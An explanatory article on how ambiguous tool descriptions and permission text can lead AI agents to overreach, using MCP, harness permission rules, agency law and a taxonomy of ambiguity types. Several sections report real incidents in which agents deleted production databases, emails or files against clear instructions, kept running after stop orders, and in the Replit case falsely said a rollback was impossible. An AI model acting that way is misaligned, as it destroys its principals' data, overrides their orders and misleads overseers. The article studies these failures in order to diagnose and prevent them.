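# Ambiguity in natural-language tool and permission specifications for AI agents

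## What an agent reads before it acts

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop, with effects outside the conversation. The tools are ordinary software that can, for example, search a mailbox, send a payment or delete a file. The model usually cannot see their code. It works from text, which includes a short description of each tool, instructions from the organisation that runs the agent, and a request from whoever wants something done. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

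Programmers used to write limits on what a program may do in a form that a machine could check. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts role-based access control, which either allows or forbids each action, with the natural-language instructions that define an agent's authority. These instructions depend on context and can often be read in more than one way. An agent that interprets them differently from the person who wrote them may act on the wrong object or do more than anyone wanted.

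### The path of a tool call

As an example, an imaginary web shop keeps its files in cloud storage containers called buckets and uses an agent to manage them. The harness is the software between the model and the storage. It supplies the model's context, runs its tool calls and decides which of them need approval.

The harness starts by assembling the context. The system prompt goes at the top and contains standing instructions from whoever deploys the agent. The shop's operations manager has included this permission: "You may clean up old test files and backups that are no longer needed".

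A common way to connect an agent to its tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, according to Granados (2026) in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*. Its latest version dates from 28 July 2026. In MCP, servers offer the tools, and the harness, called the "host", runs a separate client for each server it connects to. According to MCP's description of its architecture, the host is responsible for consent and security policy.

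The client sends the server a `tools/list` request to find out what it offers. The server returns an entry for each tool, with a name, normally a plain-language description, and a machine-readable parameter schema that defines the tool's inputs. A sample entry in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is named `get_weather` and described as "Get current weather information for a location". Its schema lists one required input, `location`, a string described as "City name or zip code". An entry can also carry annotations, such as a flag for tools that may destroy data.

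The tool's developer writes all of this, usually without knowing who will use the tool or for what. The description is optional, and the Model Context Protocol schema likens it to a "hint" for the model. The protocol doesn't check the description against what the code does. The shop's storage tool has the description "Manages storage buckets and their contents", which is all the tool's developer tells the model about what the tool is for.

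In conventional MCP set-ups, the harness loads tool definitions before the user makes a request (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026, *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*). In a newer design, the model writes a program that calls the tools, and once the request has arrived it loads only the definitions that seem relevant. This saves room in the context, but the descriptions fit the request no better, because their author wrote them beforehand in both designs.

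Then a colleague at the shop types the request: "Free up some space before Monday".

Model Context Protocol tools are "model-controlled", so the model can choose and invoke them based on its own understanding of the context. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a loop in which the model proposes a tool and a value for each parameter, receives the output, and then calls another tool, asks the user a question or gives its final answer. In the shop example, the model might first propose a harmless call to list the contents of the buckets. This proposal is a short structured message with the tool's name and arguments, and nothing has happened to the storage yet.

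The harness checks that message against its permission settings. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, describes three types of rules. An allow rule lets a tool run without approval, an ask rule makes the harness prompt a person, and a deny rule blocks the call. The harness tries deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. A rule that denies every `aws` command therefore also blocks `aws s3 ls`, even if an allow rule names exactly that command. Claude Code runs the operator's own checking programs, called hooks, before it checks any rules, but according to Anthropic's developer guide, a hook's approval does not switch off the deny and ask rules. Course slides from UT Austin summarize such settings as what the agent can touch and when it must ask. The web shop has an allow rule for the whole storage tool, so the call goes ahead and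 nobody sees a prompt. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, but it leaves the design of that step to the harness.

The client sends the call to the storage server with an access token as its credential. A token has one or more scopes, which are short labels for the access it gives. The shop's token has the scope `storage:write`. An authorization server issues the token, after asking the user for consent where necessary. The storage server's code determines what the scope permits, which here is listing, uploading and deleting in every bucket. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorization rules, if the token's scope were too narrow, the server should refuse the call with an error naming the scopes it needs. A client acting for a user should then normally try to obtain a wider token, so a refusal can lead to a request for more access. However,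 authorization is optional in MCP, and servers that run on the user's machine over the simplest connection are supposed to take their credentials from the environment.

The server runs the call and returns the result, which the harness adds to the model's context. The shop's agent now has this list in front of it:

| Stored in the buckets | Number |
|---|---|
| Old test files | 200 |
| New test files | 50 |
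| Old test backups | 40 |
| Old production backups | 30 |
| New production backups | 5 |

"Production" is the live shop that customers use, not the copy that developers test on. The model must choose its next call, and any deletion it proposes goes through the same checks as the listing did.

### What the software enforces

By the time the list came back, at least four parties had supplied text or settings, and the software had treated their contributions very differently.

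| Text | Who writes it | What the software does with it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, with the permission in it | The organisation that deploys the agent | Passes it to the model |
| Tool name and description | The tool's developer | Passes them to the model; a call must use an existing name |
| Parameter schema | The tool's developer | Passes it to the model; the server must check inputs |
| User's request | The user | Passes it to the model |
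| Permission settings | The harness's operator or user | The harness allows, blocks or asks |
| Token scope | The service defines the labels; an authorization server grants them | The server refuses calls outside it |

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code enforces permission rules, not the model. Instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do but not what Claude Code allows. The manager's sentence about old test files is an instruction of this kind, so Claude Code does not enforce it. If the model misreads the sentence, no later step will catch the mistake unless someone has also written the limit as a rule or a scope.

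The enforced texts are exact only about what they cover. A schema check can confirm that a file path is a string, but not that it is the right path. A Claude Code rule against `git push` does not match the same command written as `git -C . push`. The server is least able to check whether a call is right. MCP's designers wanted servers to receive only the context they need, not the whole conversation. This is sensible for privacy, but it means that the storage server receives a bucket and a path without the permission or request that led to the call.

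Whether an agent *can* take an action depends on its tools, the harness's settings and the token, but whether it *may* take that action depends on its principal. The scope of the principal's permission, meaning the actions and objects it covers, can be much smaller than the token's scope. For example, Zhang and colleagues note that being able to delete the files in a workspace does not give an agent permission to do so. In their tests, they deliberately left the unauthorised action technically possible, along with a proper way to finish the task. The agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs.

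Their opening example shows why harm is a poor test. Emily asks her agent to look through her inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but in the process it archives several threads and deletes a handful of promotional emails. She loses nothing of value, but the agent did something she had not asked for. This is overreach, an action outside the intended permission, whether or not harm follows. Emily's case is an over-scope action, one that is broader or more destructive than the task required or the permission allowed. If she had asked the agent to delete one newsletter and it had deleted another, that would have been a wrong-target action.

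An agent can also be unable to do something it is allowed to do. The call then fails, and somebody has to widen the agent's access. This is a nuisance, but the error is visible, whereas an action that exceeds the agent's permissions can look exactly like success.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

Three different faults can leave a reader unsure what a text permits.

A text is ambiguous when it has two or more plausible readings. "Email the customers with invoices" could mean sending invoices to the customers or emailing only the customers who have invoices. Both readings are definite, and the writer probably noticed only one.

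A word is vague when its meaning has borderline cases. In "delete large files", the word "large" has a single meaning. A 50-gigabyte file is large and a two-kilobyte file is not, but competent speakers would hesitate or disagree about some files in between.

A text is underspecified when the text and its context together do not settle which action the writer intends. In an example from She and colleagues, a user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request. The agent could pay it, reject it, or show it to the user and ask. Studying the wording more closely will not help, because the information needed to choose is missing. She and colleagues treat this as the main difference between underspecification and ambiguity, which is a property of the language itself. The same request would be clear if the user had already told the agent that they always pay that supplier.

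The same context can make an ambiguous sentence clear. If the shop has just finished a batch of invoices and not sent them, hardly anyone would misunderstand the instruction to email the customers. Ambiguous text is therefore a risk, but it causes problems in practice only when nothing else the agent has read rules out the wrong reading.

She and her colleagues go further and count it as a failure when an agent acts on one reading of an underspecified request without asking, even if that reading is possible. That seems right in the payment example. Taken literally, though, nearly everything an agent does would fail the test, since no request fixes the order of the steps or the wording of an email. An assistant that asked about each of these would be of little use. The test needs a way to separate the gaps a principal expects the agent to fill from those it must not fill on its own.

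### Bounds that nobody wrote down

Zhang and colleagues had to solve a version of this problem to score their agents. They started from 44 documented cases of an agent going beyond its instructions. For each case, they recorded the instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions, according to the source, were outside the assignment. This works well for a test built on past events but is less help to someone who is writing a permission today and wants to know what it covers.

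Courts have had to answer that question for human agents, because employers and clients rarely spell out everything they want either. American courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law. Under the text in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has "actual authority" to take an action when it reasonably believes, in accordance with what the principal has expressed to it, that the principal wants it to act that way. The agent has a duty to stay within that authority.

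Under § 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reprints with worked examples, an agent's authority covers acts that the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and also acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Lawyers call the first part express authority and the second implied authority. If the agent knew that the principal attached a particular meaning to the words, that meaning governs. Otherwise, whether the agent's reading was reasonable is judged by how a reasonable person in its position would have read the words in context, including the circumstances the agent had notice of and its duty of loyalty to the principal.

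Someone who agrees to drive a package across the country for another person may buy petrol at that person's expense, even if nobody mentioned it, but may not sell that person's house. Permission for one act does not by itself cover another bundled with it. An agent whose task is to buy first-edition gaming books may sign a purchase contract, but has no authority to agree to a clause the seller has slipped in that sends the buyer's unrelated injury claims to arbitration. The casebook takes a variant of this example from a 2018 decision, in which a tax and estate-planning lawyer had signed an arbitration agreement inside a client's hospital admission form. The court held that the lawyer lacked the authority to do so.

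DeMott (2015), who was the Restatement's reporter, writes in *Defining agency and its scope* that an agent must interpret instructions as it reasonably understands the principal would wish at the moment of acting. Under the Restatement, an agent's authority also ends once circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. A standing permission in a system prompt may be months old by the time a model acts on it, and the principal may no longer agree to it.

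Under this standard, an outsider can examine what was "intended". A principal's unstated wish does not narrow the permission if the agent had no reason to suspect it. If Emily tells her agent to delete all promotions but privately hopes to keep one, she has made a mistake in her instruction and the agent has not overreached. To justify an action, the agent needs a reading that a reasonable person in its place would have adopted, not just any reading that allows the action.

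Applying this standard to software is an analogy, and it has gaps. Powell points out that under the Restatement only a person can be an agent, and a computer program is merely an instrumentality of whoever uses it. An article in the JOLT Digest accepts this but still argues that an AI agent working through a user's account has narrower rights than the user, limited to the delegated task and what is necessary or incidental to it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds a close match between implied authority and the computer science problem of getting a system to do what its designers want when the stated objective is incomplete. Kolt, as summarised in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), is more cautious, warning that the extent of an AI agent's authority and discretion can be hard to establish. The same survey objects that this whole approach rests on the common law and leaves out other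 legal traditions.

These objections mainly concern who is liable. The standard's central question is still useful to someone who writes or reviews a permission, and it does not require the software to have beliefs or duties. They can imagine a careful human assistant in the agent's place, with exactly the same context, and ask what that assistant would have taken the principal to mean. In the web shop, the principal is the shop itself, and both the manager and the colleague speak for it. The assistant would have the manager's sentence about old test files and backups, the colleague's request for space before Monday, the one-line tool description, and a list of 325 stored objects.

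## Working out whether ambiguity caused an overreach

Suppose the web shop's agent deletes the 30 old production backups, and the manager decides to reword the permission, "You may clean up old test files and backups that are no longer needed". That may be the right repair, but new wording wouldn't fix the problem if the agent mistook the production backups for test backups, or if the harness dropped the permission from a long conversation before the model proposed the deletion.

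An investigator should first confirm that the agent caused the damage. In a case discussed on Hacker News, a developer blamed Claude Code for lost work, but later found that a tool they had built and were running for testing kept resetting their working folder, destroying all uncommitted changes.

### Collecting the texts and testing the readings

The investigation starts with everything in the model's context when it proposed the call, including the results of earlier calls and any project rule files. The harness's log of what it sent to the model is better evidence than the instruction file on disk, because an instruction can be on disk but missing from the context. Permission settings and credentials are separate evidence, because they explain why the call went through but usually not why the model proposed it.

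The next step is to write down every reading a careful person could give those texts. It is best to do this before looking closely at the action, because anyone who knows what the agent did can usually find a phrase that seems to allow it. A colleague who has not heard about the incident is a good person to ask.

If "old test" in the manager's sentence describes both "files" and "backups", the permission covers old test files and old test backups. If it describes only "files", the permission also covers any backup that is no longer needed, including production backups.

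The investigator can then compare the action with each reading. Deleting the old production backups fits the wider reading, as long as nobody needs them, so ambiguity is a plausible cause. If the agent had deleted the 50 new test files instead, the deletion would fit neither reading, so something other than the sentence's ambiguity would have caused it.

In a real case of this kind, described in the Reddit post *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, a user asked Claude to clean up the packages in an old code repository. "Clean up" is vague, and two programmers might well disagree about which packages should go. But the command in the log was `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, and no careful person would read the request as permission to delete `~/`, the user's whole home folder.

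When the action does fit a reading, the investigator still has to ask what a careful assistant would have done with that reading. If the assistant would have adopted it without hesitation, the agent stayed within its permission and the mistake is in the specification. With the production backups, a careful assistant would probably have noticed the wider reading and asked somebody before deleting anything that belonged to the live shop. An agent that deletes them without asking has overreached, even though the ambiguity helps to explain why it did so.

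### Rival causes

Even a good fit does not prove that the wording caused the action. Five other causes can produce the same result.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A clear rule disregarded | The rule was in the context, and no careful reading of it allows the action | The rule had dropped out of the context, or does not cover the action |
| A rule lost from a long context | The log of what the model received no longer contains the rule | The agent acknowledged the rule just before acting |
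| A false belief about the environment | The action would have been within the permission if some untrue fact had been true | The agent had described the object correctly shortly before |
| A credential with more power than its holder knew | The call would have failed with the access the holder meant to give | The holder had knowingly given that access |
| An attacker's instruction | An outsider's text in an email, web page or file asks for the action | The context contains no such text |

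Here, "false belief" means that the agent's calls would make sense only if something untrue were true, such as a live database being a test copy. Investigators can look for this in the log without settling whether a language model has beliefs.

A December 2025 incident with the coding tool Cursor shows how the log can be used to separate two of these causes. Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged this and then immediately ran more commands. The acknowledgement shows that the harness had passed the instruction to the model. A member of Cursor's team admitted a critical bug in the mode that should have enforced such limits, so the software also failed.

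Several causes can combine, so it helps to ask whether the action would still have happened without each one. Sometimes the investigator can test this in a copy of the environment by changing only the suspect sentence and running the task several times, since a model can act differently on the same text. If the shop's agent still deletes production backups when the permission covers only "old test files and old test backups", the original wording probably did not cause the deletion.

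### The Replit code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an app on Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. He had put the project under a "code and action freeze" (Fortune, 2025). Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025) gives the instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent deleted the live database anyway, on 18 July according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*.

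The database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr. The agent told Lemkin that restoring them was impossible. A day later, he reported that he had tried the rollback and it had worked, in a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025).

"Code freeze" alone would be somewhat ambiguous, since a reader could take it to protect the program but not the data. "Code and action freeze" removes that ambiguity, and so does "no more changes", because emptying a database is clearly a change. Ambiguity therefore explains almost none of the overreach, and the best diagnosis is that the agent disregarded a clear rule.

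A false belief about the app's database may have made the damage worse. SaaStr's team had not realised that the test and live versions shared one database, and SaaStr reports that the agent ran its destructive commands after some queries came back empty. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an "agent in development deleted data from the production database", in a post that SFist (2025) reproduces. Perhaps the agent's commands were meant for disposable test data, but they would still have broken the freeze, which made no exception for such data.

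The harness may have dropped the instruction from the model's context before the deletion, and this is harder to rule out. SaaStr describes more than 100 hours of work up to that point, which is long enough for early messages to be dropped. Only someone with access to Replit's logs could check whether this happened.

Retellings of an instruction are also unreliable. SaaStr writes that the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze, but in The Register's report, Lemkin's remark about the eleven warnings directly follows a different complaint, that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. An investigator therefore needs the original messages. Even the "NO MORE CHANGES" wording is secondhand, because Tom's Hardware took it from the agent's own list of the orders it had broken.

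### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

That list was a reply to Lemkin, who had asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission during a freeze. The agent said it had and called the deletion a catastrophic failure. When he pressed it for reasons, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking".

A model writes an apparent confession like this one the same way it writes other text, by continuing the conversation. By then the conversation contains the deletion and an angry user's verdict on it, so an apology that accepts the verdict is likely whether or not the verdict is right. The model can reread its earlier calls and messages, but it has no separate record of why it chose one call over another, and nothing in a log could confirm that it panicked.

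In the same conversation, the agent claimed that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin could check that claim, and it was false. There is no reason to trust the agent's statements about its own motives more than its statements about the database.

Explanations are still useful as leads. In the home-folder case, Claude found the command responsible in the user's log and said that the agent had included `~/` "accidentally". Anyone can check the command against the log, but "accidentally" is a guess about the cause that the log can't support or refute.

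Text that the agent wrote before or with the call is better evidence, because hindsight cannot have shaped it. For example, a comment inside a deletion command can show which objects the command was meant to delete.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, connected her email inbox to OpenClaw, an agent she ran on a home computer and controlled by chat from her phone. Her request was much like Emily's in the previous section, but it explicitly banned acting without her approval. She told the agent to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and added, "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

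The agent started deleting emails, and one of its commands carried the comment "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a keep list. Within about two minutes, Yue wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands. She had to run to the computer to stop it. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

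Yue's instruction, "don't action until I tell you to", was not ambiguous as written, because it has only one careful reading. The comment in the command also rules out a slip, since it shows that the agent was deliberately clearing out old mail.

Yue says the harness lost her instruction during compaction, in which a harness replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary because the conversation has grown too long for the model. Her set-up had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. If she is right, the investigator has to read the summary as well as the original message. A summary that mentioned sorting old mail but not the need to wait would have seemed to allow deletion.

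This diagnosis fits the facts better than the explanation that the agent disregarded a rule, and it suggests a different fix. Yue could have put exactly the same sentence in OpenClaw's `MEMORY.md` file, whose contents effectively survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware.

However, compaction does not explain why the agent continued despite the messages to stop, because those messages were new. Either the harness did not pass them to the model while it was busy, or the model received them and carried on. The time at which the harness delivered each message would show which happened. The investigator should also check whether the emails the agent had read contained instructions, because strangers can write to an inbox. Yue did not suggest that any did.

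Particle's *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* describes screenshots in which the agent admits that it violated Yue's instructions. This admission doesn't rule out Yue's theory that the instruction was no longer in the agent's context when the deletions began. Yue had just complained to the agent, so the admission shows only what was in its context after the complaint.

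### The PocketOS database

Jer Crane founded PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Crane posted the next day that the agent came across a credential that did not match and set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. He writes that it found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single `volumeDelete` call, which took nine seconds.

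The volume held the production database, and its backups disappeared with it. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had a record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway later recovered all the data.

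Crane does not quote his request, but he and Railway agree that nobody told the agent to delete anything. The standing rules are known mainly from the agent's reply when Crane asked it for an explanation. They included an emphatic order never to guess and the instruction "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asks for them. Crane confirms that these rules are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and his own project rules.

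The second rule has a gap, because deleting a storage volume is not a command in git, the system that keeps the history of a project's code. An agent could read the rule as a complete list of forbidden actions and conclude that everything else is allowed. A careful assistant would not, because someone who may not overwrite the code's history without being asked would be unlikely to assume that they may destroy a disk, least of all to fix a mismatched credential. A wider ban would have been better, but the gap explains little of what happened.

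A false belief may explain more, since the agent wrote in its reply that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* rightly advises readers to be skeptical of such details because they come from the chatbot. Even if this detail is true, it explains only why the deletion affected production. Deleting a staging volume would also have been an overreach, because the task did not call for it.

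Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line tool. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) calls it a "long-lived account-scoped token" found on a developer's machine. The two descriptions are compatible, since Crane gives the token's purpose and Railway gives its access, which covered everything in the account. The command that Crane published went to Railway's general API, not to the separate MCP server that Railway had been advertising to users of AI agents, so The Verge is mistaken in writing that the token worked through Railway's API for AI agents.

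The two sides disagree about whether Crane could have chosen a weaker token. He writes that every Railway token had full power and that nothing warned him. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and a project token could be narrowed to a single environment. These limits restrict where a token works but not which operations it can perform, so a token for managing production's domains might still have been able to delete production's data. Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to pick.

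Unclear text contributed to the PocketOS deletion, but it misled Crane rather than the agent. He writes that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. The token's permissions explain why the deletion worked, but not why the agent proposed it.

### Mistaken environments in July and September 2026

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Russian for "The database is destroyed. It is my fault"; Antipov, 2026) describes a developer who connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The developer allowed the agent to study the code, run commands and fix problems with the database's structure and content. The agent then ran `prisma migrate diff`. Prisma is a tool that keeps a database's structure consistent with the code.

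The command has a setting for the address of a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds. The agent entered the address of the live database instead. Prisma reset all 22 tables, including users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables were not recreated because the old files Prisma used to rebuild the structure did not include them. Backups and other sources saved much of the data, but the developer had to rebuild the site.

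The permission was broad enough that a careful person could have altered tables under it, but no reading of it allowed wiping all of them. Antipov attributes the wipe to the agent mistaking production for a temporary environment. However, the agent could also have run the same command knowing that the database was live, if it assumed that the command would only read it. The word `diff` suggests a comparison, and the setting's name, `--shadow-database-url`, doesn't indicate that Prisma will empty whatever database it receives.

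The right repair depends on what the agent misunderstood. If the log shows that the agent referred to the database as live just before it ran the command, the misunderstanding was about the tool, and a clearer description of the setting might have prevented it. If the agent treated the database as a test copy throughout, the developer needed a separate test database or at least an unmistakable label. Of the incidents here, this is the most likely case of unclear tool text misleading the agent itself, but that hasn't been confirmed.

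The deletion of 48,218 files in September 2026 is easier to diagnose. A developer had given Claude Code eleven repair jobs on software for analysing stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent was to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the original working environment alone. The first ten jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", the set of copies used for testing.

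*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) traces the deletion to a script the agent wrote to remove the old copy of the mirror, because the existing script could not refresh it in place. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the live project and deleted files there. In 103 seconds it deleted 55,550 files, only 7,332 of which belonged to the mirror. It also damaged the project's local Git history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. These figures come from the developer, and nobody has independently confirmed them. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the original Reddit post has since disappeared.

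Deleting the old mirror was a reasonable part of rebuilding it, and the ban on touching the originals was clear. The agent's script makes sense only if the agent believed the mirror's folders were ordinary folders, so the overreach came from a false belief about the environment rather than from ambiguity.

The request made clear what the developer wanted, even though it did not mention the links. The agent's mistake came from a missing fact about the disk, not from an underspecified request. An investigator can tell these faults apart by adding the missing fact, leaving the instruction as it is, and asking whether a careful reader would now know what to do. Here, "The mirror contains links to the live files" would have been enough. With an underspecified request, such as "handle this payment", more facts about the payment may still leave the reader unsure whether to pay it.

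### Where clearer text would have helped

Publicised incidents are a poor sample for judging how often ambiguity causes overreach. People post about an agent when the damage is dramatic, and an agent that disobeys an explicit order in capital letters makes a better story than one that acts on an ambiguous instruction. Someone whose agent archives the wrong emails after a loosely worded request may never notice, or may blame their own wording and say nothing. Ambiguity could therefore be a common cause of small overreaches even if news reports rarely mention it.

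The well-known cases show that a clear rule can fail. Lemkin, Yue and the owner of the 48,218 files had each unambiguously ruled out what the agent went on to do. Yue's instruction needed to be kept somewhere safer in the agent's memory, and the owner of the files needed a script that checked for links. At PocketOS, a wider ban on destructive actions might have helped, but the agent had already been told not to guess.

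The companies' own repairs limit the damage even when a model acts against a clear instruction. Replit began to separate test databases from live ones automatically, and Railway made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours.

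## Classifying the ambiguities in tool and permission text

Replit and Railway changed their software, but the web shop still has to fix the sentence "You may clean up old test files and backups that are no longer needed". The right fix depends on what is ambiguous. Repeating a word can clarify which nouns "old" describes, but not how old the items must be. A cut-off date would settle the age, but not who decides that a backup is no longer needed.

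Requirements engineers, who write down what software must do before anyone builds it, sort ambiguities by their cause. Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003), in *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, distinguish lexical, syntactic, semantic and pragmatic ambiguity, and add vagueness, generality and language error as related problems. Massey, Rutledge and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements*, list six types for engineers whose software must comply with a law: lexical, syntactic, semantic and referential ambiguity, vagueness, and incompleteness.

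The two lists differ mainly in what they count as ambiguity. Massey and colleagues include vague and incomplete sentences because these have no single clear interpretation. Berry and colleagues treat vagueness as closely related to ambiguity but distinct from it, and point out that engineers use the word "ambiguity" for both bad wording and missing information.

### Faults in words and grammar

A lexical ambiguity arises when a word has several meanings. Related meanings are easier to confuse than unrelated ones, such as "bank" meaning a riverbank or a place to keep money. For example, the tool description "Removes a user from the project" could mean that the tool takes someone off the project's member list or that it deletes their account. An agent that calls the tool to tidy the member list might delete the account and everything in it, which would be an over-scope action.

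Some words can refer either to one thing or to a whole type. In Berry and colleagues' example, "I like this jacket", the jacket can be a single garment or a product line. The tool description "cancels a calendar event" is ambiguous in the same way if the calendar contains weekly meetings. An agent asked to cancel Tuesday's meeting could cancel the whole series.

Other risky words look exact but are ambiguous. "Up to" may or may not include the limit, and "include" can mean "consist of" or "contain". If a tool "deletes backups up to the given date", readers can't tell from the description whether it also deletes the backup made on that date.

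A phrase or sentence is syntactically ambiguous when it has more than one possible grammatical structure. A "Tibetan history teacher" may teach Tibetan history or come from Tibet. Similarly, "the old customer database" could be an outdated database or a database of former customers that the accounts department may use every day. An agent with permission to delete it could understand every word and still delete the wrong database because it misread the structure of the phrase.

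A phrase can also attach to different parts of a sentence. In "delete the files in folders created last week", thephrase "created last week" can describe either the files or the folders. If someone moved ten years of contracts into a new folder last week, an agent would delete the contracts if it took the phrase to describe the folders, but not if it took it to describe the files.

Coordination ambiguity arises when "and" or "or" joins several words and a modifier could describe one or all of them, as in "young man and woman". The manager's sentence has this ambiguity, and so does the US rule on health record software that Massey and colleagues studied. The rule requires that users can "electronically record, modify, and retrieve" a patient's vital signs, where "electronically" could describe all three verbs or only the first.

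Berry and colleagues have a separate category for language errors, such as a misplaced "only". Strictly, "I only saw one movie today" means that the speaker saw the movie but did not hear it, although most people take it to mean one movie and no more. Most people would likewise read the permission "You may only read files in the reports folder" as putting other folders off limits. On the strict reading, it limits the agent to reading the reports and does not restrict access to other folders. Berry and colleagues note that people who share the same habits understand each other, and that misunderstandings arise when a strict writer has a loose reader or the other way round.

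### Faults in logic and context

In a semantic ambiguity, the words and grammar are clear but the sentence has more than one logical meaning. The cause is often a small word such as "all", "a" or "not". "All lights in the room are connected to a single switch" could describe a room with one switch or a room with many. Similarly, "All deletions need an approval" could require one approval for each deletion or one for the whole batch, so an agent with one approval from the manager might delete hundreds of objects.

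"Do not delete all backups" is worse. It could forbid deleting any backups, or only forbid deleting every one. Under the second reading, an agent could delete 74 of the shop's 75 backups and still comply.

A pragmatic ambiguity depends on the context in which someone reads the sentence. Often a pronoun could refer to two things, which Massey and colleagues list separately as referential ambiguity. An agent that reads "Copy the orders table to the test database, then empty it" could empty the test database or the shop's orders table. Words such as "now", "here" and "current" also refer to different things depending on when and where someone reads them. If a system prompt allows the agent to delete "files from before today", "today" might mean the day the manager wrote the prompt or the day the agent acts on it, in which case the permission covers more files each day.

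Verbs, like adjectives, can be vague. Berry and colleagues warn against "support", "handle" and "process", and the shop's tool description, "Manages storage buckets and their contents", uses a similar verb. Listing the contents is clearly part of managing them, but emptying a bucket is a borderline case. An agent could infer from the description that emptying buckets is a routine use of the tool.

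General words have no borderline cases. "Cousin" covers male and female cousins, and people can talk about someone's cousin without specifying which. Berry and colleagues leave generality out of their advice because whether it causes trouble depends on what the writer and reader expect. In a permission, however, a general word can be dangerous, because the permission applies to everything the word covers. Permission to delete "backups" covers production backups as plainly as test backups.

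Massey and colleagues call a grammatical sentence incomplete if it has too little detail to convey a needed meaning. This incompleteness is close to underspecification. Their example is a pasta recipe that lists flour, eggs and salt without quantities. The health records rule similarly requires that "certain users" be able to adjust warnings about drug interactions, but doesn't identify those users. If a permission reads "certain staff can approve deletions", an agent may accept approval from any staff member.

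### Twelve readings of one sentence

The manager's sentence has several of these faults. "Old" and "test" come before two nouns joined by "and", so the words can be grouped in three ways. The table shows how many of the shop's 325 stored objects each grouping covers, leaving aside for now whether anyone still needs them.

| Grouping | Old test files | Old test backups | Old production backups | New production backups | Total |
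|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [old test files] and [backups] | 200 | 40 | 30 | 5 | 275 |
| old [test files and backups] | 200 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 270 |
| old test [files and backups] | 200 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 240 |

All the production backups are safe only if "old test" describes both nouns. In the middle row, which is easy to overlook, "old" describes both nouns but "test" describes only the files, which exposes the 30 old production backups but not the five new ones. The totals of 275 and 270 differ only by those five, but they are the backups the shop would need first if its live database failed.

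The clause "that are no longer needed" can attach only to "backups", which it directly follows, or to the files as well. If it limits only the backups, the agent may clear out all 200 old test files, including any that the shop's developers still use.

"Clean up" has at least two senses here, deleting the objects or archiving them elsewhere. Combined with the three groupings and two attachments, these two senses give twelve readings.

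Context removes some of the uncertainty. The colleague wants to free up space, so archiving the objects in the same buckets would be pointless, but moving them to cheaper storage would fit the request. The groupings are also nested, with the 240 objects among the 270 and the 270 among the 275. An agent that touched only old test files and old test backups, and only those that nobody needed, would be within the permission under all three groupings and both attachments.

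Even if the manager chose one of the twelve readings, two questions would remain that grammar can't settle. One is how old an object must be to count as "old". The agent's list already divides the objects into old and new, but the manager might draw the line elsewhere and has to choose a limit. Berry and colleagues describe borderline cases as resistant to inquiry, because no amount of analysis or research can settle whether, for example, a man 1.8 metres in height is tall.

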